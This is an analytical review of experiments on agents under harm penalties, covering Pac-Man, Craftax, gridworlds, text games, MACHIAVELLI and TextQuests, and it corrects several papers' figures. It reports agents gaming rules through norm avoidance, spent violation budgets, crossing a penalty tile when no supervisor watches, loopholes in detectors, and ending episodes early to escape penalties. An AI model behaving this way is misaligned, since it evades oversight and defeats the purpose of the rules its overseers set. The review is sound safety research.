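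The team tried 100 penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. As the penalty rose, agents ate fewer ghosts and scored less, until both effects levelled off. The selected penalty was 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. With it, agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game. Their average score fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869, a smaller loss than the value of the ghosts they had stopped eating.

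The search favoured large penalties partly because it weighted compliance ten times as heavily as the score. Risk may also help explain why a penalty just over 200 would be too small. Suppose a corridor saves Pac-Man 10 steps but carries a 2 per cent chance of running into a scared ghost. With a penalty of *p*, taking the corridor gains 10 − 0.02(*p* − 200) points on average. A penalty between 200 and 700 would therefore deter Pac-Man from eating ghosts deliberately, but not from taking the corridor.

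Very large penalties cause a different problem. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car for which avoiding collisions takes absolute priority over everything else. It would never leave the garage. (Penalty size matters in the Jiminy Cricket text games too, as the next section explains.)

### Using up an allowance

Designers who think zero harm is unrealistic can allow a fixed number of violations per episode. If a violation within the allowance increases the agent's total reward, the best policy is to use the allowance on the violations that increase it most.

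Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a taxi in a small grid where one rule prohibited driving on the pavement. When allowed one violation, the taxi took a short cut across a pavement tile, which an otherwise identical taxi allowed no violations did not do. Alcaraz presents this as intended behaviour, and it is a failure only if the designers meant the allowance for emergencies.

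Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested allowances in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights. They wrote three rules and trained separate agents on each:

- **No Killing:** killing a harmless cow, bat or snail is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
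- **Sustainability:** the agent can collect 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away is a violation.

An agent trained on the game reward alone had an average return of 37.05. It killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes and took about 5 units too much wood in Sustainability.

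In the basic set-up, each violation subtracted 10 points. Some episodes ended at the first violation, some at the fourth, and some continued regardless. When episodes ended at the fourth, an agent could commit three violations and continue, but it would lose points by doing so. Singh and colleagues estimate that a violation earns about 2.5 points in No Killing and 1.1 in Sustainability, so an agent that killed three times would gain about 7.5 points and lose 30. Agents trained with these penalties committed almost no violations, and their average return was between 31.5 and 31.9.

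Other agents had a violation budget that was worth using. Their objective multiplied the game score by almost 1 while the episode was within the budget and by almost 0 once the episode exceeded it. Each violation also subtracted 1 point. With a budget of one kill, the first kill gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points, and the second reduces a score of about 34 to almost 0. The best policy is therefore to kill once and stop. The researchers set the penalty below the gain so that agents would have a reason to use the budget.

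The agents used their budget of one kill in about half of the episodes (48 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 56 per cent in another) and exceeded it in only 0.4 per cent. They left larger budgets mostly unused. With a budget of four, even the worst tenth of episodes averaged only 2.10 kills, and the average return was slightly lower than with a budget of one. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first kill, which makes sense in a game that rewards achievements. In Sustainability, a violation gained only about 0.1 points after the penalty, and agents seldom used the allowance.

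The team also tried training a neural network to reproduce the rule from labelled examples. For Proportional Force, none of the example episodes contained more than one violation, and the network's ratings of episodes with more violations made no sense. At a game score of 40, it rated an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one at −26.2, so an agent that had already broken the rule once could have improved its rating by breaking it twice more.

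### What the averages hid

Two agents can both average half a violation per episode if one kills a single creature in every second episode and the other kills ten in one episode out of twenty. Only the first stays within a budget of one violation in every episode. Singh and colleagues argue that ethical agents should be judged on the whole distribution across episodes, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

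They therefore tested every agent in the same version of the game, with no penalties and no early endings, and counted every violation. Ending an episode at the first violation would have hidden any others the agent would have gone on to commit. The game's achievement flags would also have hidden repeated harm, since they record only the first kill of each type of creature.

The table compares three No Killing agents with similar returns. The second trained with a penalty that rose when kills averaged more than 0.5 per episode and fell when they averaged less. The third had a fixed penalty equivalent to 1 point per violation. Since a kill is worth about 2.5 points, this agent could still gain points by killing, and it killed something in 76 per cent of episodes.

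| Agent | Average return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed low penalty | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The most striking contrast, between 1.04 and 2.20 kills, is largely visible in the averages too, since the agent with the fixed penalty also killed nearly twice as often on average. The agent with the limit on its average is a better comparison for the budget agent, because the two have almost the same return and violation rate. The averages hid only a small difference between them.

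The difference was larger in Sustainability. At similar returns, the budget agent committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for the agent with a limit on its average. In the worst tenth of episodes, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations and the other agent averaged 3.73. If a tenth of all the budget agent's episodes had at least two violations, its worst tenth would average at least two, so its figures are consistent only if the paper averaged them over separate training runs. There were only three runs per setting, and one Sustainability run collapsed.

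The budget agents could also see their running totals of reward and violations, so that they could tell how much of the allowance remained. To check whether this information explained the results, the researchers gave it to agents with fixed penalties. Those agents' worst episodes were about as bad as before, so the objective seems to have made the difference.

The moral argument for judging harm by episode is weaker than the measurements. Sparing one cow does not bring back another, whether they are in the same episode or different ones. If every death matters equally, ten deaths in one episode are as bad as ten deaths across ten episodes, and the average is the right measure. The distribution matters when harm compounds, as when a forest can no longer regrow, or when designers have promised a limit for each episode. Singh and colleagues themselves accept averages where only the long-run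 total matters, as with power use.

### Making the norm not apply

In *norm avoidance*, an agent obeys the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. Alcaraz illustrates this with people who reportedly adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go out for walks.

The formal definition covers an agent that does what a norm normally forbids while an exception suspends the norm. This counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

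- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent could not reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

The printed definition requires both excuses, which hardly any action could satisfy, but the worked examples accept either.

Alcaraz describes a vegan Pac-Man that may not eat ghosts in general but may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent gains by seeking out orange ghosts. If a ghost is worth 200 points and each step loses 1, an agent that walks 20 steps to a scared orange ghost and eats it gains 180 points. Triggering an exception benefits the agent whenever the forbidden act earns more points than the agent loses in setting it up. A larger penalty would not help,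 because the agent never incurs it.

The thesis credits this case to *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), but none of the eight sets of rules they tested includes this exception. They did test a related exception, in which the ban on eating ghosts lapses for the rest of the game once Pac-Man has broken it. A separate program, the supervisor, blocked forbidden moves and let Pac-Man break the ban only when every available move would break it, usually because scared ghosts were closing in from both sides of a corridor.

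Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, but the supervisor recorded only 55 violations because the ban had lapsed by the time Pac-Man ate the other 42. Under the ordinary ban, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in the same number of games. Most of the increase came from ghosts eaten after the ban had lapsed. The 2022 team suggests that the extra reward drew the agent into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but the difference between 55 first violations and 43 could easily be chance.

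The same team also tried to keep Pac-Man out of such situations by forbidding it to eat power pellets. It then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games, down from about 91 per cent. The supervisor kept blocking moves that the agent had learned to prefer, and Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it.

Another version of the taxi grid gives a clearer case of norm avoidance in a trained agent. The taxi normally loses 1 point per step, or 0.5 if it drives fast. Speeding is against the rules unless the taxi is late, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late. In this version, the taxi lost no points for time until it had a passenger. The trained taxi waited for evening, picked up its passenger and drove fast to the destination. It earned 140.5 points, the maximum possible, with no violations.

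That total matches 45 points for the pick-up and 100 for the delivery, minus 0.5 for each of nine fast steps. At the legal speed, the same trip would earn 136, so the agent gained 4.5 points by waiting. If it had lost 1 point for each step of waiting, as in the original version, a five-step wait would have cancelled the gain.

#### Holding the agent responsible

Alcaraz proposes three ways of preventing norm avoidance, all of which hold the agent responsible for suspending a norm if another available action would have made the suspension less likely. In the basic method, the agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes breaches of norms that it was responsible for suspending, and only then maximizes reward. Pac-Man would be responsible for walking up to the orange ghost, so it would give up any number of points to avoid eating the ghost.

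The thesis tests these methods on six small decision problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit when it is behind schedule, so it can wait at a stop to collect extra passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, and the basic method did so in four. In one of the basic method's failures, a car drove on the pavement to get round an obstacle, although a legal detour existed. The car had not put the obstacle there, so the method did not treat the car as responsible.

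A second method, which also prefers the most compliant route to a goal, got five of the six cases right, and the third got all six. The third method makes an allowance for agents that suspend a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, an agent might share electricity with its neighbours and so become entitled to buy more. Alcaraz says readers who disagree with this allowance may prefer the second method.

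The perfect score shows that the third method satisfies the definition, but it is limited evidence because the six cases are based on the same distinctions as the definition. The tests did not include the waiting taxi or Pac-Man, and none of the methods handles cases where two agents suspend each other's norms.

### Keeping the detector quiet

A harmful act can also go unpenalized because the detector misses it, much as the bucket in the tomato garden hid the dry plants. In the Absent Supervisor grid, a short cut crosses a penalty tile that deducts points only when a supervisor is present. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the short cut earns 47 points before any penalty, the safe route earns 41, and the penalty is 30. An agent that cannot tell whether the supervisor is present therefore gains 6 − 30*q* points on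 average by crossing, where *q* is the probability that the supervisor is there. Crossing gives the higher average score only if *q* is below 20 per cent. In this grid *q* is 50 per cent, so such an agent should take the safe route. An agent that can see the supervisor scores highest by crossing whenever the supervisor is absent.

Craftax has similar gaps. During training, the penalty applies once per step, so an agent that kills two creatures in one step loses 10 points instead of 20. Each kill earns 2.5 points, so the agent would have to kill five at once to gain more than it loses. The distance rule in Proportional Force is easier to get around, because an agent can let a hostile creature come within five tiles and then kill it, which counts as defense. The rule also penalizes some real defense, such as killing a distant archer who is shooting at the agent. The experiment could not show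 whether an agent would learn to use this loophole. Even the agent trained without penalties broke the rule only about 14 times per million steps, so there was little to gain by evading it.

### Ending the episode early

An agent can avoid all later penalties by ending the episode, and it benefits whenever continuing has a lower expected return than stopping. This is why some of Çağatan and Zhao's language models learned to drown themselves on the island.

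Rules that end the episode after a violation are meant to be strict, but their effect depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. Let *V* be the expected return from behaving well for the rest of the episode. A violation that ends the episode gives a higher return than behaving well when *g* − *p* is greater than *V*. In Craftax, *V* is normally positive because the agent keeps earning points, so an early ending adds to the penalty. If *V* is negative, an early ending offsets the penalty by sparing the agent further losses. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, has 30 steps left and cannot complete its task. It loses 10 points if it hurts somebody now and ends the episode, but 30 if it behaves well.

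The threat of an early ending also deters an agent less as the episode runs out. If a kill earned 2.5 points and the penalty were 2, an agent with most of the game ahead of it would not risk ending the episode. On the last step, it would have no future rewards to lose, and killing would gain it half a point.

A penalty tied to a deadline can fail in a similar way if the deadline never comes. In one experiment, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined the vegan rule with a conflicting rule that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Agents trained with the DQN algorithm broke the deadline rule in 41 per cent of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game on average. In about half of the games, then, Pac-Man broke neither rule, because it ate no ghost and never reached 100 points. These games count as compliant, but the agents won only 18 per cent of games overall. The cause is probably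 poor learning, since agents trained with PPO won 82 per cent of games under the same penalties and usually ate one ghost.

An agent that earns points for every step on which it obeys a rule has the opposite incentive, to make the episode last as long as possible. This is why the Pac-Man agents are penalized for violations instead of rewarded for compliance.

### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

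Gallego tested a method that warns a language model about dangerous steps instead of assigning harm a numerical penalty. The model plans its moves in a gridworld and is then told its reward and which steps, if any, were dangerous. Each warning is a single bit, with no explanation or measure of severity. After every three episodes, the model rewrites a short list of rules for itself. It carries only this list into the next round, and its weights do not change.

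The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three rounds per run and three runs per grid. The table gives the median hidden performance in the last round, with Claude first and Gemini second. The table compares the method against a fixed prompt and against a version that revised its rules without receiving the warnings.

| Grid | Fixed prompt | Revises rules without warnings | Revises rules with warnings |
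|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 38 / 35 | 35 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
| Safe Interruptibility | 38 / 14 | 38 / 14 | 42 / 14 |
| Absent Supervisor | 17 / 17 | 17 / 41 | 25 / 41 |
| Boat Race | 20 / 20 | −10 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| Whisky and gold | −4 / −4 | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 |

The Sokoban result is the clearest counterexample to the problem of agents accepting a penalty to earn more reward. Both models learned to take the safer route, which earned 43 visible points, instead of pushing the box into a corner, which earned 45. Their rules were to avoid danger regardless of the reward they would lose. In Absent Supervisor, for example, one rule was that no reward could justify entering the penalty tile. Both models also stopped triggering warnings in five text scenarios about workplace tasks, such as moving a database.

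The paper's text reports a hidden score of 41 for both models in Absent Supervisor, but its table gives Claude a median of 25 and a range of 17 to 41. Claude's three runs must therefore have scored 17, 25 and 41, so only one found the fully safe route.

Gallego also concludes that revising rules using reward alone makes models less safe. Only the Boat Race results clearly support this, and that comparison is flawed because models in the version without warnings received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, including dangerous ones. The models may have been responding to this false reassurance as well as to the reward.

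The main limitation is that the warnings came directly from the hidden performance function, so the detector was almost perfect. The paper reasonably argues that people can often recognize a dangerous action even when they could not write a rule against it. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, hidden performance fell by 15 per cent on average and by 59 per cent in Absent Supervisor. The experiments did not include missed warnings, which Gallego expects to be more damaging. An agent would cause missed warnings by doing harm that the detector cannot register.

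## Harm scores in text games

A text game can contain hundreds of possible thefts, lies and killings, which researchers must combine into one number to compare agents. In most of these experiments, the agent plays for the game's own points and never sees the harm score. The score has no effect on its training, so the agent cannot learn to exploit it. The agent usually does harm because the game's points do not count harm, rather than because it has found one of the ways around penalties described above. Only a few experiments use harm labels in the agent's reward or its choice of actions.

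### How Jiminy Cricket scores harm

Hendrycks and colleagues labeled acts in the 25 Infocom games of the Jiminy Cricket collection. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Degree | Examples of harm to others |
|---|---|
| 3 | killing a person, torture |
| 2 | injury, theft, killing an animal, intending to kill someone |
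| 1 | trespassing, lying, eavesdropping, rudeness, killing a small plant |

A failed attempt is one degree lower than the completed act, so attempted theft has degree 1. An act counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even when something else justifies it. Breaking into a house therefore counts as harm even if the player does it to save somebody inside.

The main score, Immorality, is the sum of the degrees of all harms to others in an episode. Good acts do not reduce it. Saving a life has its own label, with degree 3, which counts toward a separate total.

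### Adding up degrees

The degrees rank harms, with murder above theft, but don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. Adding the degrees treats them as amounts, so three trespasses equal one murder, and two thefts are worse than one murder.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users can choose other weights, for example by counting murder 100 times as heavily as theft. Their own results show that the choice matters. They compared two ways of stopping an agent from taking harmful actions. One used a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, and the other used a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. The agent with the moral model had the lower total, 1.90 against 2.44. For acts of degree 3 alone, the order was reversed, with 0.054 for the moral model and 0.040 for the pleasantness model. If a theft still counted 2 and a murder counted 200, the totals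 would be about 5.4 and 5.1, and the pleasantness model would come out ahead. (The paper describes the drop from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34 per cent, but it is 26 per cent.)

The sum also counts repeated harms without limit. In the game *Starcross*, an agent trained on the game's points had an average harm score of 10.76 in episodes of at most 100 actions, more than three times its average across all the games. We can't tell from the total whether the agent killed several people or trespassed ten times.

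### Dividing by progress

An agent that gets further into a game meets more situations where it can do harm, and some puzzles require harm. To allow for this, Hendrycks and colleagues also report Relative Immorality, which is the harm score divided by the percentage of available points the agent earned.

| Player | Harm | Progress (%) | Harm per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
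| Agent trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The human expert, who follows a short route to the maximum score, does about five times as much harm as the random agent but has a ratio about 22 times better. Only an agent with perfect knowledge of the harm labels had a lower ratio, 0.04. The ratio reflects a real difference, since the expert finishes the game with few unnecessary harms while the random agent does harm and makes almost no progress. But a player who makes more progress can also do more harm at the same ratio. A player who murdered ten people while finishing a game would have a ratio of 0.3, far better than the 0.85 of the agent trained on points.

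The ratio fails completely when a player makes no progress. NAIL, an older agent that follows hand-written rules, lost points on average when it started late in the games, and the paper leaves its ratios blank for those starts. A negative ratio would have looked better than the zero given to a player that did no harm, and more harm would have made it look better still.

Even the expert's ratio depends on how the researchers set up the test. To expose agents to later scenes, they started episodes at five points along the expert's route, from the beginning to 80 per cent of the way through, and measured progress as a share of the points still available. The expert's harm was 22.76 and its ratio 0.23 from the beginning, compared with 5.52 and 0.06 from the last starting point. The expert followed the same route in both cases, but the ratio fell because completing the last fifth counts as 100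 per cent progress, just as completing the whole route does. The headline harm figure of 14.12 is the average over the five starting points, so it understates the harm in a full game.

For trained agents, the ratio also depends on when the episode stops. Their harm grew at a nearly constant rate, but they earned most of their points early, so each additional percentage point of progress came with more harm than the last. An agent could improve its ratio by stopping after it had collected the easy points.

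### Penalizing harm and blocking it

The games sometimes award points for harm. In the experts' walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. One game awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives none for helping an old man. Still, most of the trained agent's harm was probably not a way of earning points. Its harm score was only 14 per cent higher than the random agent's, and in *Starcross*, where it did the most harm, its progress was slightly below zero.

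Hendrycks and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the harm. Both began with an agent called CALM, in which a small language model suggests commands and a second network, trained by Q-learning, rates them. With reward shaping, the agent lost 0.5 points for each immoral action. With policy shaping, its reward stayed the same, but before the agent chose a command, the program subtracted 10 from the rating of any command judged immoral. They tested each method with the true labels and with a language model that guessed whether a command was immoral.

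| Method | Who judges the action | Harm | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nobody | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | language model | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Blocking | language model | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | true labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Blocking | true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With perfect labels, the penalty left almost ten times as much harm as blocking did. Much of the difference comes from the way CALM chooses. It picks among commands at random, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the power of each rating. If a harmful command and a harmless one would otherwise have equal ratings, a penalty of 0.5 makes the harmful one *e*^−0.5, or about 0.61, times as likely as the harmless one. Subtracting 10 makes it about 0.00005 times as likely. An agent that had learned the penalty perfectly would therefore still do harm fairly often, even with nothing to gain. (The measured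 drop, about 60 per cent, is larger than this calculation suggests, perhaps because the ratings also include penalties for harms that come later.)

Two other differences favor blocking over the penalty. A theft that earns 5 points still earns 4.5 after the penalty. The agent also has to commit a harmful act, or a similar one, before it can learn that the act is penalized, whereas blocking works from the first step.

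The experiment therefore compares a small penalty with a very large adjustment as much as it compares two methods. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report results for a larger penalty. Neufeld and colleagues searched for a penalty that worked in Pac-Man and settled on one worth about eight ghosts. The penalty in the text games was also the same for every degree of harm, so a murder reduced the reward by as much as a trespass did, but counted three times as heavily in the evaluation.

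One advantage of reward shaping, which the paper acknowledges, is that a penalty can come after the act, when its consequences are known, while blocking requires a judgment in advance. The language model that made this judgment received only the command, in a form such as "I open the window," with no information about whose window it was.

The paper overstates how well this version of blocking worked. It reports that harm fell by 64 per cent, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39 per cent. The paper seems to have divided the reduction by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65 per cent. The same mistake would explain the 34 per cent mentioned earlier. The paper also says that harm fell in 23 of the 25 games, but its table shows 22. About half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games, harm fell by about a quarter.

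Blocking immoral actions barely reduced the agents' progress, but they earned less than 4 per cent of the available points. An agent good enough to finish a game would lose more points if it could never take the immoral actions that earn them.

### Do other people agree with the labels?

Hendrycks and colleagues checked their labels by having two annotators independently judge 42 scenarios using the same list of examples. The annotators agreed on the degree of harm or benefit 95 per cent of the time. This shows that two people can apply the list consistently, though other people might draw up a different list.

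In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had five crowdworkers judge each of 210 labelled moments from the games, using the same definitions and seeing the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 per cent of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, and on both that and who was affected 50 per cent of the time. They matched the whole label, including the degree, only 24 per cent of the time.

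The workers did not agree very well with one another either, so the original labels are not necessarily at fault. But a score that sums degrees of harm depends on the part of the label that people agreed on least. Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by ignoring the degrees and counting each harmful act once, including acts that harm the player. This removes the noisiest part of the score but worsens its other problem, since a trespass now counts as much as a murder. They report that including the degrees would not have changed their conclusions.

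#### Changing what the agent considers

Their own agent, GALAD, reduces harm at an earlier stage. It relies on a small model to suggest actions. Before that model is trained on example commands, a large language model trained on moral judgments rates them. Commands it rates as immoral have less influence on the training, so the small model learns to suggest them less often. The agent then learns to play for points in the usual way.

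| Agent | Harm | Progress (%) | Harm per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CALM with blocking | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with blocking | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues say that GALAD reduces harmful behaviour by 25 per cent compared with the next best agent. That figure refers to harm per unit of progress, which was 0.33 for GALAD and 0.44 for the other agent. The amount of harm itself was 15 per cent lower.

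In the last two rows, the agent with a reward penalty did 30 per cent less harm than the agent trained to prefer bad actions, but it also made less progress, so the two have the same ratio. Someone who saw only the ratios would miss the reduction in harm and conclude that the penalty had no effect.

The agent trained to prefer bad actions also earned almost exactly as many points as CALM, so preferring harm gave it no advantage. This fits the view that most harm in these games is incidental. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think that penalising or blocking harmful actions makes training noisier because the agent has to balance two aims. The results are consistent with that. However, adding the true labels to GALAD reduced harm to 0.45 with progress of 3.52 per cent, so a good enough judge seems to make the two aims much easier to balance.

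### MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI in 2023, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. A language model wrote the harm labels, and the researchers checked them against human judgments.

The labels feed three main measures:

- **Violations** counts the scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against deception, stealing or killing.
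- **Disutility** counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.
- **Power** adds up the player's gains in money, physical power, social influence and influence over others' well-being.

Counting harmful scenes avoids adding up degrees of harm, but it ignores how severe each harm is. Burning down a village in one scene and insulting a shopkeeper in another each add 1 to disutility.

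MACHIAVELLI then rescales each measure so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. A score of 95 therefore means 5 per cent less harm than random choices would cause, but the remaining harm could still be large. Averaging rescaled scores can also mislead. Suppose the random agent commits 100 violations in one game and 1 in another, while a trained agent commits 50 and 2. The trained agent has nearly halved the total, from 101 to 52. But if each game is rescaled before averaging, it scores 50 and 200, and its average of 125 is worse than the random agent's 100.

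#### Training on points and steering away from harm

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* tested several agents on ten of the games. An agent trained only on points scored more than twice as high as the random agent and committed 62 per cent more violations. This is clearer evidence that pursuing points can increase harm than Jiminy Cricket provides. However, the ten games come from a test set of 30 that Pan and colleagues selected because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them, so the result does not show how often points and harm rise together across all 134 games.

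The researchers then steered the trained agent without retraining it. For each kind of harm, they trained a classifier that reads the scene and rates each available action. The steered agent's probability of choosing an action *a* is

π(*a*) = (1 − α) × P(agent chooses *a*) + α × P(classifier favours *a*),

where α sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0 the agent plays as it learned to, and at α = 1 the classifier makes every choice.

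| Agent | Points | Killing | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 95 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 102 | 106 |
| Guided by the true labels | 13.1 | 30 | 82 |

In the steering and true-label rows, each agent avoided one kind of harm. The killing column comes from the agent steered away from killing, and the last column is the average across all the agents, each steered away from a different violation.

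At full strength, steering the agent away from killing reduced killings by 69 per cent compared with the agent trained on points. Total violations stayed close to the random agent's level, because an agent that avoids one kind of harm may still commit others. Steering at half strength removed the extra violations and about four-fifths of the extra points.

The formula helps explain why steering with α = 0.5 is weak against an agent that strongly favors a harmful action. If the trained agent would be certain to choose killing without steering, it will still choose it with a probability of at least 0.5, whatever the classifier predicts. The blocking in Jiminy Cricket does not impose this minimum.

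The artificial conscience, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, subtracts a harm penalty from the agent's ratings during training. It left slightly more violations than half-strength steering but kept almost 90 per cent of the extra points. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* concludes that steering aligns agents better than earlier methods, but the numbers above support this only if points matter very little. Steering's real advantage is that a user can change which harms the agent avoids without retraining it.

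### Results for language models in 2025 and 2026

The agents in Jiminy Cricket rarely got far, but modern language models do much better in the same games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave each model up to 500 steps per game, once with the publisher's hint booklets and once without. They replaced the games' points with a list of milestones, because the original points often reward exploration more than progress through the story. The harm score is still the sum of the degrees of harm, averaged over the 25 games.

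| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Grok 4 and o3 can be compared without a ratio because they made almost the same progress when playing without hints under the same step limit. Grok 4's harm score was over 60 per cent higher. Hints let o3 nearly double its progress with slightly less harm, so getting further in these games does not require doing more harm. Each model played only once in each condition, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

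Phan and colleagues let five of the models continue from 500 to 800 steps. Without hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8 to 41.2 per cent and its harm score from 17.2 to 26.2, so it did harm at a roughly constant rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.2 percentage points of progress, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. It did harm about two and a half times as fast in the last 300 steps as in the first 500.

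Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. This rate would show the change in Gemini's behaviour, and GPT-5's two results would be similar. But if the rate were used as a target, an agent that did its harm in 500 steps could halve its rate by then typing "wait" 500 times.

Models can return to any earlier point in the game, which also complicates the scoring. The progress score is based on the furthest point a model reached, while the harm score, as defined, adds up every harmful action it took. If a model killed a guard, then went back and tried talking instead, the killing would still count. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the model's tendencies, but less so if it is meant to measure what happened to the guard.

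#### MACHIAVELLI in 2026

Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, an entry in a public collection of AI tests, has the latest MACHIAVELLI results, from June 2026. It gives scores for three models on the 30 test games. The random agent scores 100 on every measure, and a higher score is better only for achievements.

| Model | Achievements | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 92.1 | 101.6 | 99.0 |
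| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 101.1 |

All three models committed nearly as many violations as an agent choosing at random, but this does not show that they lack moral sense. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a post by the developer who ran the tests, explains that the prompt contains only the current scene, so a model cannot remember whom it has deceived or what it promised. Each model played each game once, and Haiku unlocked fewer achievements than the random agent, which suggests that it was not playing effectively. The results do not support a ranking of the three models, and they leave out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released a day after the tests.

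These harm scores now also count toward broader comparisons of models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests. The others cover risks such as jailbreaks and overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6 out of 100, when the index appeared in late 2025. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether a model improved by killing fewer characters or by becoming less overconfident.

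### Missing counts and exploited counts

When an agent trained on points robs a house, the Goodhart failure is in the game score, which rises while the agent's conduct gets worse. The robbery is not evidence that the agent found a gap in the harm count. The repair is to make harm affect the agent's choices. Whether the harm count can be exploited matters only after that change.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, used simpler games to isolate the problem of a payoff that leaves out a harm. In one, a language model runs a company that competes with another for users. If only one company trains its product on data that violates users' privacy, it gets three-quarters of the market. The payoff counts users and ignores privacy. Across several such games, nine models chose the moral option between 7.9 and 76.3 per cent of the time. Every model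 chose that option more often than in versions of the same games without a moral setting, so the models did respond to considerations that earned them nothing. The prompts did not tell the models to maximize profit, and the low scores partly reflect what each model assumed its job was.

Only agents whose behaviour depended on the harm labels could provide evidence that a harm count was exploited. One possible source is the reward penalty in Jiminy Cricket, where harm was 1.26 when the penalty used the true labels and 2.15 when it used a language model's guesses. The agent penalised using the guesses may have learned to favour harms that the language model missed, such as "take the necklace" where "steal the necklace" would have triggered the penalty. Alternatively, the language model may have missed the same share of harms throughout training. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report whether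 that share grew during training, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

The closest case to an exploited count is in a bachelor's thesis, *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (Lubbers, 2023). Lubbers relabelled the game *Suspect* and built four agents whose choices depended almost entirely on the moral labels. Two always preferred the most moral action and two the most immoral. One agent of each kind also considered game points when no moral choice was available, and for these two agents the moral label had a weight of 100,000. Three of the four agents got stuck in loops and made no progress, while the immoral agents' harm scores kept rising.

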